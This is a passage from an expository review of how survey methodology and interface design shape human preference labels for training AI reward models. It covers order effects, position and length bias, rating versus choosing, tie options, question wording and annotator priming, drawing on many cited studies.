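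Fatigue could explain the drop in the second round, when annotators saw the same 50 tweets again. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, motivated misreporting. In surveys where a "yes" brings further questions, some respondents learn to say "no" to finish sooner. This explanation fits the five-layout experiment poorly because everyone in the split layouts answered both questions about every tweet, so saying "no" didn't save any work.

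In an earlier experiment, some answers let people skip a question. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined the structure of a hate speech task and the order of its items. According to *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets. Some chose the best category from a single list. Others were asked about hate speech first, and about offensive language only if they said no. A third group was asked about offensive language first, and about hate speech only if they said yes. Each version came with and without a "don't know" option. The shares in the table come from Kern and colleagues, except for the last column, which is the remainder.

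| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, "yes" ends the item | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, "no" ends the item | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-step versions, annotators more often gave the answer that ended the item early. They found more hate speech when "yes" let them move on, and more harmless tweets when "no" did. Motivated misreporting would produce this pattern, but the experiment can't establish it as the cause because the versions also differed in the order of the questions. In the third version, annotators who thought a tweet was hateful but politely worded could also answer "no" to the first question and never see the second, where they could have labeled it as hateful.

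For preference labels, this is a reason to check what each choice requires annotators to do next. If only "much better" required a written explanation, annotators would have an incentive to choose "slightly better". That is an inference from hate speech labelling and surveys, but the incentive to avoid extra work would be the same.

### The influence of earlier items

The items annotators have just seen also affect how they judge the next one. In a contrast effect, the judgment moves away from the preceding item, so a mediocre email looks better after a terrible one. In an assimilation effect, the judgment moves towards the preceding item, so the same email looks worse.

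The 2022 experiment produced a large contrast effect. Annotators marked a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is far bigger than any difference between layouts in the later experiment. But the result comes from only 20 tweets, and Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, calls it initial evidence.

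Contrast is only one way an item can affect the rating of the next. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for correlations between successive labels in three existing datasets. They found that a poor item could push the next item's rating up or down, and that annotators could become more or less likely to repeat a label. Developers therefore can't correct for these effects by assuming they always run in the same direction.

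Labels may also drift over a session regardless of which items came before. Beck reports that in a 2024 follow-up with Eckman and others, annotators became significantly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on, although the effect was small. They may have grown tired, become used to the language, or learned to apply a stricter standard. Random order spreads this drift evenly across items but doesn't remove it. Beck points out that random order conflicts with active learning, in which the model being trained selects the items that would benefit it most to have labeled next.

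Earlier items should influence comparisons of AI answers less than ratings of single answers. Both emails to the landlord follow the same previous pair, so a contrast with that pair should raise or lower the rater's opinion of both by a similar amount, without changing which one the rater prefers. But InstructGPT's contractors rated outputs one at a time before ranking them, and a plain four-sentence email could easily have earned a 6 after a rambling answer and a 4 after a polished one.

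### Left or right, first or second

Annotators comparing two answers may favour one side of the screen. The largest count comes from schools. No More Marking's *superintelligent judges* describes a database of 37,264,475 decisions in which people chose the better of two pieces of writing, and they chose the left one 51% of the time. If the software assigns sides at random, the preference for the left is real but tiny. The judges were assessing pupils' work, not AI answers, but the task is very similar.

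The closest figure for preference labels shows the opposite pattern. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset with six grades and no tie. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with the rest averaging out to no preference. The researchers suggest that annotators may have been more impressed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

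The details don't show whether position or quality explains the gap. Most of it (3.7 of 5.1 points) comes from tasks where one response was only slightly better. A position effect should matter most in those tasks, but a small difference in quality would leave much the same pattern. The second response also received the higher helpfulness rating more often (39.3% to 33.9%), which might reflect better responses or the same position effect on the ratings.

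Such counts can mislead when the correct answer is not placed at random. In one set of science questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the first of four options was always correct. People chose it 38.2% of the time, well above the 25% expected if they favoured no position, but they may have chosen it because it was correct. In other sets, where the order was random, people chose the first option only 20.9% of the time, so if anything they avoided it.

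Even if position caused the entire gap in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, it would change few labels. Excluding undecided tasks, the second response won 53% of the time, equivalent to a bonus of about 0.13 points in the Bradley-Terry model. An email that 73% of annotators prefer would win about 76% of the time in the favoured position and 70% in the other. With random placement, the average would still be about 73%. Non-random placement is a larger risk. If one model always fills the second slot, for instance, a reward model could learn to favour that model's style.

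Position may have a stronger effect when one choice takes less effort. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for comparing AI programming assistants, which shows two code suggestions, one above the other. Programmers accept the top one with tab and the bottom one with shift and tab, and the tool counts each acceptance as a vote. A programmer who is used to accepting suggestions with tab might never read the second. Chi and colleagues therefore randomised which model came first, and they interpreted the median of seven seconds before voting as a sign that people considered both suggestions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used only votes for the second suggestion, which is a more cautious approach.

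People may also assume that the order means something. In interviews and observations for *Grounded Copilot* (2022), some programmers believed the tool had ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. Annotators who see two neutrally labelled answers have less reason to assume a ranking.

The influence of order may also depend on what people are reading. In an experiment in *First Impressions* (2026), an AI-written summary changed people's ratings more when they saw it before user reviews than after. The user reviews had the same influence in either position. The participants combined several texts into one opinion instead of choosing between them, so the result is only loosely relevant to preference labels. None of these figures comes from an experiment in which people judged the same pair of AI answers with the sides swapped.

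### AI judges and position

Experiments of that kind are common for AI judges, the language models that developers use in place of human annotators. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, the models contradicted themselves in 24% to 53% of pairs by choosing the same position both times. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. Human choices in the same data split evenly between the positions only because the researchers assigned positions at random after people had voted.

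These figures are not estimates for people, and they are not directly comparable with the human counts. No More Marking found that an AI judge changed 23% of its decisions when the two stories swapped places, and contrasts this with the 51% of human decisions that favoured the left. The AI figure is the rate of changed decisions, while the human figure is the share of choices for one side. Even if every changed decision had favoured the story shown second, the model would have chosen that position 61.5% of the time across both orders. The share of human decisions that would change after a swap is unknown. Measuring it would require a baseline, because people also change their answers when nothing is swapped. In Jenke and King's surveys, they changed 23% of their answers when they saw the same question again.

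### Length, formatting and speed

Other aspects of how an answer looks, such as its length, may matter more than its position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two answers side by side and asks which they prefer. Users preferred an answer 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

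Longer answers may simply contain more of what users want, but the screen also affects how people read them. On a large monitor, an annotator may see both landlord emails in full, while on a phone the longer one may run off the bottom of the screen, hiding its invented lease clause. Scale AI's figures do not separate any preference for detail from any effect of the screen.

Formatting depends more directly on the setting. Many models write in Markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks and hash signs to mark bold text and headings. Scale AI's application displays these symbols as formatted text, and users tended to prefer answers with more formatting. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini formatted their answers inconsistently and ranked lower. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the public ranking Chatbot Arena, makes a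 similar adjustment for length, headings and lists.

If the page showed the raw symbols, raters might well score a heavily formatted answer lower. But these adjustments are based on comparing different answers, and a model that writes neat headings may also write better prose. To isolate the effect of the display, a study would have to show raters the same answer with and without formatting.

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) tested whether the way text appears on screen affects how people judge it. Its 297 participants imagined writing stories or business texts with AI tools. The tools' suggestions appeared in normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or at 600 words per minute backwards or in random order. Participants rated the text's quality highest at 600 words per minute in normal order, which is slightly faster than most people read.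 They found the tools less trustworthy when text appeared backwards or in random order. Participants rated single passages and did not choose between two.

Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after allowing for length, formatting and the overall strength of each model. Its researchers suspect that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Their application displays both answers as the models write them, so users can see which is slower. Copilot Arena waits until both suggestions are complete before showing either.

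## Ratings, rankings and the option to call a tie

Developers can collect the same judgment in several forms. An annotator who finds the short landlord email slightly better can give it a higher score, click on it, or place it above the other email in a list. The winner sometimes changes with the response format, which suggests that annotators are not always just reporting a settled opinion.

### Five response formats

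| Format | What the annotator does | How the answer becomes training data |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | Scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 7 | The reward model learns to predict the score, or the developer compares scores to create pairs |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | Each choice becomes one record of a preferred and a rejected answer |
| Graded preference | Picks the better answer and says by how much | Developers often drop the grade and keep the winner |
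| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Each pair in the ranking becomes a record |
| Rubric score | Checks one answer against a list of criteria | The developer adds up the points, and the total can serve as a reward |

If annotators use the scale consistently, scores show how much they prefer one answer to another, which a simple choice between the two does not. However, two answers with the same score yield no winner. Rating nine answers takes nine judgments, while comparing every pair takes 36.

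### When a rating and a choice disagree

Suppose an annotator rates answers one at a time. The annotator first sees the long email, B, and gives it a 6 because it is firm and well organised. Twenty answers later, the annotator sees the short email, A, and gives it a 5 because it is polite but thin. The developer compares the scores and records a preference for B.

A week later, the same annotator sees both emails on one screen. The lease clause in B stands out because A has nothing like it. The annotator rereads the request, finds no mention of a lease, and picks A. The annotator has now produced two contradictory records. If both go into the training data, the Bradley-Terry model fits this pair best by giving the two emails equal scores.

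Psychologists have studied such reversals since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles. One offered a high chance of a small win, and the other a low chance of a large win. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts, whereas choosing draws attention to the odds.

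Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that preferences can also reverse when people see the options together. He asked participants what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27 against $19). A torn cover is easy to notice, but it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary for comparison. In the email example, a reader can easily judge B's polish alone but would more easily notice the invented clause beside an email that lacks one.

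Lichtenstein and Slovic varied the kind of answer they asked for, while Hsee varied whether people saw the options together or separately. A developer who switches from single ratings to pairwise choices changes both, so either change could explain a difference in the labels.

### Ratings and choices for the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of this with AI answers. It used 500 pairs of short answers, all written by Alpaca-7B, a small model. Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two answers in each pair, with the option of calling them equal. Four people judged each answer or pair. The researchers combined three of the four judgments, converted the ratings into a winner or a tie for each pair, and checked whether the two formats gave the same result.

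| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same winner, or both gave a tie | 40.6% |
| One format gave a winner and the other a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as roughly 60% inconsistency, but about three-quarters of it comes from pairs where only one format produced a tie. The two formats gave opposite winners in only one pair in seven, although that is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

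Ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, and direct comparisons in 30.9%. Around 80% of human ratings were above 4, so most answers received one of only three scores, which made ties more likely. The comparison screen also discouraged ties by labeling that option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". People rating answers couldn't follow similar advice because they didn't know which two answers the researchers would compare. The label may therefore explain as much of the gap in tie rates as the difference between rating and choosing does.

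The ratings and choices also came from different people, and people disagree even when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the combined choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between the ratings and choices in the table. The table compares combined judgments, which should be steadier than one person's, so the format probably had some effect, but the 60% figure doesn't measure it.

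In a further test, annotators saw both answers on one screen and rated each from 1 to 7. Their ratings gave a different result from the single ratings in 58% of pairs. The scale was the same, so the difference might come from seeing the options together, as Hsee described, but again there is no figure for how often two sets of single ratings would disagree.

Annotators' explanations suggest how a reversal could happen. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, following a long list of rules. Neither answer contained a blank. Raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly by checking each against the rules. But two of the three people who compared the answers chose the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Someone looking for differences between two answers may give less weight to faults they share.

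It is less clear whether choosing between answers generally favours style over accuracy. *Peering Through Preferences* reports the opposite of this example in its abstract, with people rating denser answers higher but favouring accuracy when choosing.

AI judges show a pattern like the one in the example. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but did not follow the instructions. GPT-4 identified the better answer 82.8% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 77.7% of the time when it compared them. On ordinary answers, it agreed with human judgments more often when it compared answers (67.9%) than when it scored them separately (54.6%). But those human judgments were also choices between two answers, which may have favored comparison.

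Bansal and colleagues also found that the format people use to evaluate finished systems can affect whether one appears better than another. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new requests. Human judges then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The system trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings 39.2%. When people rated each answer on its own, the two systems were within a point of each other.

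### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Rubrics are supposed to make judgments more consistent by breaking quality into parts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them with 51 lawyers on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision and so on. For any given task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. The dataset contains 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

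Yang and colleagues found that lawyers choosing between two documents picked the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and chance would give 50%. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. Choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for rubric scores. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5, which makes the gap look much bigger than it does in the percentages.

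Much of the advantage may come from length, because the better documents were usually longer. In 300 extra comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker document to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document. If that share held for all the pairs, the lawyers would choose the better document about 56% of the time without the effect of length, close to the rubric's 54%. Length may have helped the rubric scores too, and a longer legal document may be better if it covers more exceptions.

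The rubrics also may not have been designed to detect these differences. About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. To confirm that the three levels differed, Yang and colleagues used an experienced lawyer's review and GPT-5.4, which chose between the documents in each pair. An independent check using rubrics might have favoured different documents. The result is good evidence that lawyers can compare documents quickly, but weaker evidence that their choices are more accurate than rubric scores in general.

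The time saving also depends on the number of documents. Three documents make three pairs, so both formats needed three judgments. At the same speeds, scoring nine documents would take about 43 minutes and comparing all 36 pairs would take about 69, although a developer could compare only some of the pairs.

### Comparing more than two answers

Annotators can produce more records by comparing groups. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that displays a robot's movements as a map of video clips. Users select two groups of clips and say which is closer to the behaviour they want. If the groups contain five and eight clips, the software turns that one judgment into eight pairs.

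Ten people experienced in reinforcement learning used this tool and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. The group tool produced 86.7% more preference records on average. Its error rate was slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%), but ten people are too few to put much weight on that difference. The robots trained with it scored higher on average, though Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim this result is statistically significant.

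Up to eight records can come from one click, so there are fewer extra judgments than extra records. In simulations with software in place of people, the group tool's advantage over pairwise choices was no longer significant when both produced the same number of records. Participants also found the tool more demanding. The time saving may not carry over to chatbot answers, because people can take in several short clips at a glance but would have to read eight landlord emails.

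In a larger experiment, Ou, Mayer and colleagues compared six formats for judging text summaries and photo edits (*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, published in 2026 but written four years earlier). They analysed data from 360 participants, 30 for each combination of format and task. The software used each person's answers to propose new summaries or edits, and the person could stop when satisfied.

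Participants who rated one item at a time went through more rounds than those who compared two or rated several together. Judging a pair of summaries took about as long as rating one, so pairs took less time per summary. Screens with more than two items took longer than pairs overall, but no longer per item.

Ou and colleagues recommend a hybrid format in which people drag several items into slots that run from "terrible" to "excellent", each of which can hold more than one item. The format records the order of the items, the size of the gaps between them, and any ties. Participants using it called more ties and said "I don't know" less often than in most other formats. Ou and colleagues also claim that the software got better results with this format. The statistics support this more clearly for photos than for summaries, where the differences from the two other ranking formats could easily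 be due to chance. The software also learned from different formats in different ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the interface.

### Forcing a choice

Many developers don't let annotators call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) says that guidelines at the time were typically written to exclude ties, and suggests that this has probably made the data look more consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, which has no ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing annotators to choose distorts the reward model's estimate of how strongly one answer is preferred to another.

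An extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows how. It adds a number, ν, for how readily annotators call a tie:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The probability for B is the same with d replaced by −d, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If ν is 1, ties disappear and the formula is the original one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* found that a value of 3 worked well. At that value, if email A's true score is 1 higher than B's, about 48% of annotators prefer A, 11% prefer B and 42% see a tie. The score that an ordinary reward model would learn depends on how the ties are handled.

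| What happens to the ties | Share of records favouring A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| The developer drops them | 81% | 1.5 |
| Annotators have to choose and split evenly | 68% | 0.8 |
| Annotators have to choose and all pick A, the shorter email | 89% | 2.1 |
| Annotators have to choose and all pick B, the longer email | 48% | −0.1 |

Dropping ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, exaggerates the true difference of 1, while forcing annotators to guess shrinks it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* assumes that annotators who have to break a tie choose at random. This is the mildest case of forced choice in the table, because the better email still wins. If annotators use a simple rule instead, the reward model learns that rule. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, the rule was to favour the shorter response. Annotators without such guidance might pick the longer response because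 it looks more thorough, which makes B the winner in the last row.

The case for a forced choice is that someone who leans slightly towards A may call a tie to save effort, which hides their preference from the developer. If 100 such annotators have to choose and 60 pick A, the developer can see the slight preference. This only works if people break ties based on the quality of the answers. Annotators can also overuse a tie button, or underuse it after being warned to use it sparingly, so the share of ties depends partly on the setting.

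### "Don't know"

Annotators call a tie when they judge two answers to be about equally good, and choose "don't know" when they can't judge, perhaps because both answers cite a law they have never heard of. If the screen offers only one of these options, people may use it for both. All six of Ou and colleagues' formats included "I don't know". When judging summaries, people who had to rank every item without ties chose it roughly six times as often as people who could rank items equally. The difference for photos was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Some people who couldn't record a tie probably chose "I don't know" to mean that the items were equal.

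Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. The traditional argument against it is that it reduces the number of usable answers without improving the rest. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* challenges that argument with a pre-registered online experiment in the United States, in which including the option affected estimates of public opinion. The study focused particularly on differences between groups that know more or less about politics. *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* (2022) argues that such answers probably reflect a real lack of knowledge, and that omitting the option may make research less valid.

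Annotators seem to use the option rarely. In the 2022 tweet-labelling experiment by Eckman and colleagues, under 3% used it. In the dataset described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), it made up about 5% of the labels per post. The authors suspect that some of their experienced annotators avoided it.

Even rare "don't know" answers can be useful if they cluster on particular items. In the hate speech dataset, posts that divided annotators from the same country were more likely to receive a "don't know", and posts that everyone considered hateful were less likely to. A developer could use these answers to find items that need clearer instructions or an expert. Deleting them would leave the decision to the annotators who felt able to answer. That might improve labels on questions of law, but on questions of taste or politics it could give more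 weight to people who are merely more confident.

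## Question wording, background information and suggested answers

The text around two answers can also affect how people judge them. An annotation page has a question and usually instructions, and some pages add examples, background information or a suggested label. Annotators can use this guidance to notice things that matter to them, but they can also follow it instead of judging for themselves, and researchers can rarely tell which happened from the labels alone.

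### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1940, pollsters asked one group of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. When they asked a similar group whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes, although forbidding something is the same as not allowing it. In 1986, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz traced this kind of gap largely to people without a strong opinion, who tend to say no to both questions.

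Annotators may do the same with borderline answers. Suppose a chatbot explains how to pick a lock. An annotator who doesn't feel strongly about it might say no to both "Is this answer acceptable?" and "Should the chatbot have refused?" The developer would record the answer as unsafe under the first wording and safe under the second. This is an inference from opinion polls, and it applies less to a choice between two answers, where annotators can't say no.

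### Instructions that people don't follow

Clearer instructions only help if people read them, and survey respondents often don't. They also make little use of optional help. In web survey experiments that Frederick Conrad, Mick Couper and colleagues published in 2006, few respondents opened the definitions of terms in the questions, and fewer did so when it took more clicks. Annotators have a better reason to learn a definition, since they will use it hundreds of times, but they also have more to read.

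Even a direct instruction may not change what people do. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for factual errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The crowdworkers marked errors in 4.3% of the texts. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves and found errors in 20.3% of it.

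The gap between crowdworkers and researchers grew when the model had been told to write authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of these texts and the researchers in 24.6%, compared with 7.1% and 12.5% when the model wrote cautiously. Many crowdworkers seem to have judged accuracy partly by tone instead of looking things up. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap for authoritative texts is unlikely to be due to chance.

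An annotator with the same habits would probably miss the invented lease clause in the longer landlord email, especially if the email cites it confidently. Adding "check all facts" to the page might not help much.

### Two ways to judge a journey

Developers usually choose a formula for how people form preferences and then fit it to the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change how people choose so that their labels would fit the formula better. Their participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Each move normally loses a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short clips of the van, most of them three moves long.

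The researchers focused on two models of preference. Under the partial-return model, people prefer the clip with more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best possible play.

Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. In one clip it drives three cells the wrong way and picks up a coin at the end, for a score of −2. In the other it drives three cells towards the destination and scores −3. The partial-return model favours the clip with the coin. But the van in that clip needs nine more moves, so its final score can be at most −2 − 9 + 50 = 39. The other van needs three, so it can still reach −3 − 3 + 50 = 44, the best possible score from the start. The clip with the coin has a regret of 5 and the direct clip 0, so the regret model favours the direct clip.

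With these differences in the Bradley-Terry formula, the partial-return model predicts that 73% of people will choose the coin, and the regret model predicts that over 99% will choose the direct route. If a developer sees nearly everyone choose the direct route and assumes they are counting only the points within the clip, the developer will wrongly conclude that people dislike coins.

### Figures, training and a different question

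Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards each of two preference models, partial return and regret. In the first experiment, the page displayed each clip's score or its regret, without telling participants to use the figures. In the second, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice pairs with feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

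The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| What changed | People per group | Choices that fit partial return | Choices that fit regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page displayed the figures | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
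| Training in a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Only the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figures had a large effect, but a developer can only do this if they already know the correct scores, in which case they have little need for annotators. The researchers present the approach as a proof of concept.

Training had a similar effect on partial return and a smaller one on regret. However, the question's wording changed along with the training. People trained on partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the wording.

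The wording experiment is the most relevant to ordinary annotation, because any developer can change the wording of a question. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the fit to partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking about decision-making made almost no difference, perhaps because most people already judged the paths that way.

A follow-up experiment shows that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, which separated the quality of a decision from the luck of its outcome. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. The question did not significantly increase the fit of people's answers to the intended model, but it significantly increased their fit to the regret model.

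The choices in the training and wording experiments came from only nine or ten people per group, but the significance tests treat several hundred choices as separate observations. One person with an unusual reading of the question could therefore affect about 50 choices. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the wording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the first training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may have taught people the game better, or the groups may have differed in other ways.

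### Following a rule one only half agrees with

After the training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 in the group taught regret and 4.2 in the group taught partial return. In both groups, about three-quarters of choices fitted the rule.

Training people to use regret may have helped them apply a standard they already held, while training them to use partial return partly replaced their standard with the researchers'. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they tried to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. That is fair, but a developer still has to know which rule people followed. If annotators learn to choose the shorter of two emails, their labels will be very consistent but won't show which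 email is better.

Labels that followed a rule more closely did not always lead to better training either. The researchers used the labels to learn point values for the game, then tested how well a van would drive if it were steered to maximize its score under those values. Labels from people trained on partial return led to worse driving than the control group's labels. According to the researchers, this happened because very different point values can explain such choices equally well.

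### From one game to another, and to chatbots

Annotators normally judge material that differs from their practice examples. To test whether training carries over to new material, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then asked them about a spaceship game with different points. Partial-return training carried over, but regret training had no effect on how well people's choices in the spaceship game fitted the regret model.

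The researchers suspect fatigue. People trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, but they rated that difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, where 1 meant "very easy". The difficulty of the calculation may be a better explanation. Adding up a score is simple in any game, but calculating regret requires finding the best route across an unfamiliar map. Participants rated their ability to do this at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return. There was also less room for improvement, since 73% of the control group's choices already fitted regret.

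It is less clear whether any of this applies to chatbot answers. A three-move clip stops partway through a journey, so people can judge either what has happened or what it will lead to. They have less reason to separate the two when judging a finished email, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that their models of preference largely coincide when an AI makes a single decision. The participants had also learned exactly what a coin was worth, whereas politeness in an email has no exact value.

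The distinction could matter more in long conversations. If a chatbot replies to the tenant by asking what the lease says about repairs, the tenant has to wait for the email but may get a better one. Annotators might reject that reply when asked "Which reply is more useful right now?" but prefer it when asked "Which reply handles the request better?"

### What annotators believe about the AI

Background information can change a preference even when the question stays the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the inland road is better if it sometimes swerves. Someone choosing how the car should learn to drive therefore needs to know how good a driver it is likely to become.

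The researchers tested whether people take this into account. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely. A second group saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The researchers describe the effect as small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the crash would have the stronger preference 31 percentage points more often than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

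The researchers excluded 113 of 259 participants through quality checks, then removed a few more at random to make the groups equal, which left 46 people per group. They analyzed only the answers that participants were extremely confident about. This could distort the comparison, because the videos may have affected which answers people felt confident about as well as which driving they preferred.

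The evidence that the videos worked by changing beliefs is indirect. After the video, participants wrote which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated how safe each comment made the car sound. The ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash. But people who have just watched a crash will mention crashing, and the video may also have made them more worried about road safety in general.

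Accurate information about an AI's limits could still improve labels. In simulations with software in place of human annotators, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that sometimes moved at random. At three of the four rates of random movement they tried, the agent did best when the simulated annotator assumed the correct rate. At the fourth, 10%, it did better when the annotator assumed that it never moved at random.

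The researchers distinguish calibrating annotators truthfully from manipulating them. They recommend showing annotators a representative sample of what the current AI does, and warn that a developer could get the labels it wants by hiding the AI's failures. A chatbot developer could apply the same distinction to background information. If the model often invents legal clauses, telling annotators so helps them, because they can then check the landlord email for one. Showing them only the model's worst inventions would make them too suspicious of accurate citations.

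### Looking for errors before giving a score

A checklist also directs annotators' attention. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for a list of errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes, before giving an overall score. For almost every type of error on the list, overall scores were more closely related to that error when people had used the checklist.

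Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed people to give those errors more weight. Part of the difference may simply be because all the error labels came from the group with the checklist. The researchers compared that group's scores with the same people's error labels, but compared the other group's scores with labels from different people. Two judgments by the same person usually agree better than judgments by two people. Annotators who disliked a text may also have been more inclined to mark errors in it. When the researchers included texts that answered a different request, people marked more factual errors in them, although being off topic doesn't make a text less accurate.

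The checklist barely changed the average score, which was 3.65 without it and 3.59 with it, but the order of the five sources changed. Without the checklist, the model Falcon 40B came first and the human-written texts third. With it, another model, MPT 30B, came first and the human-written texts last. Most of the gaps were a tenth of a point or less, so the changes in order could be due to chance, but they show how a checklist might alter the winner without changing how strict people are overall.

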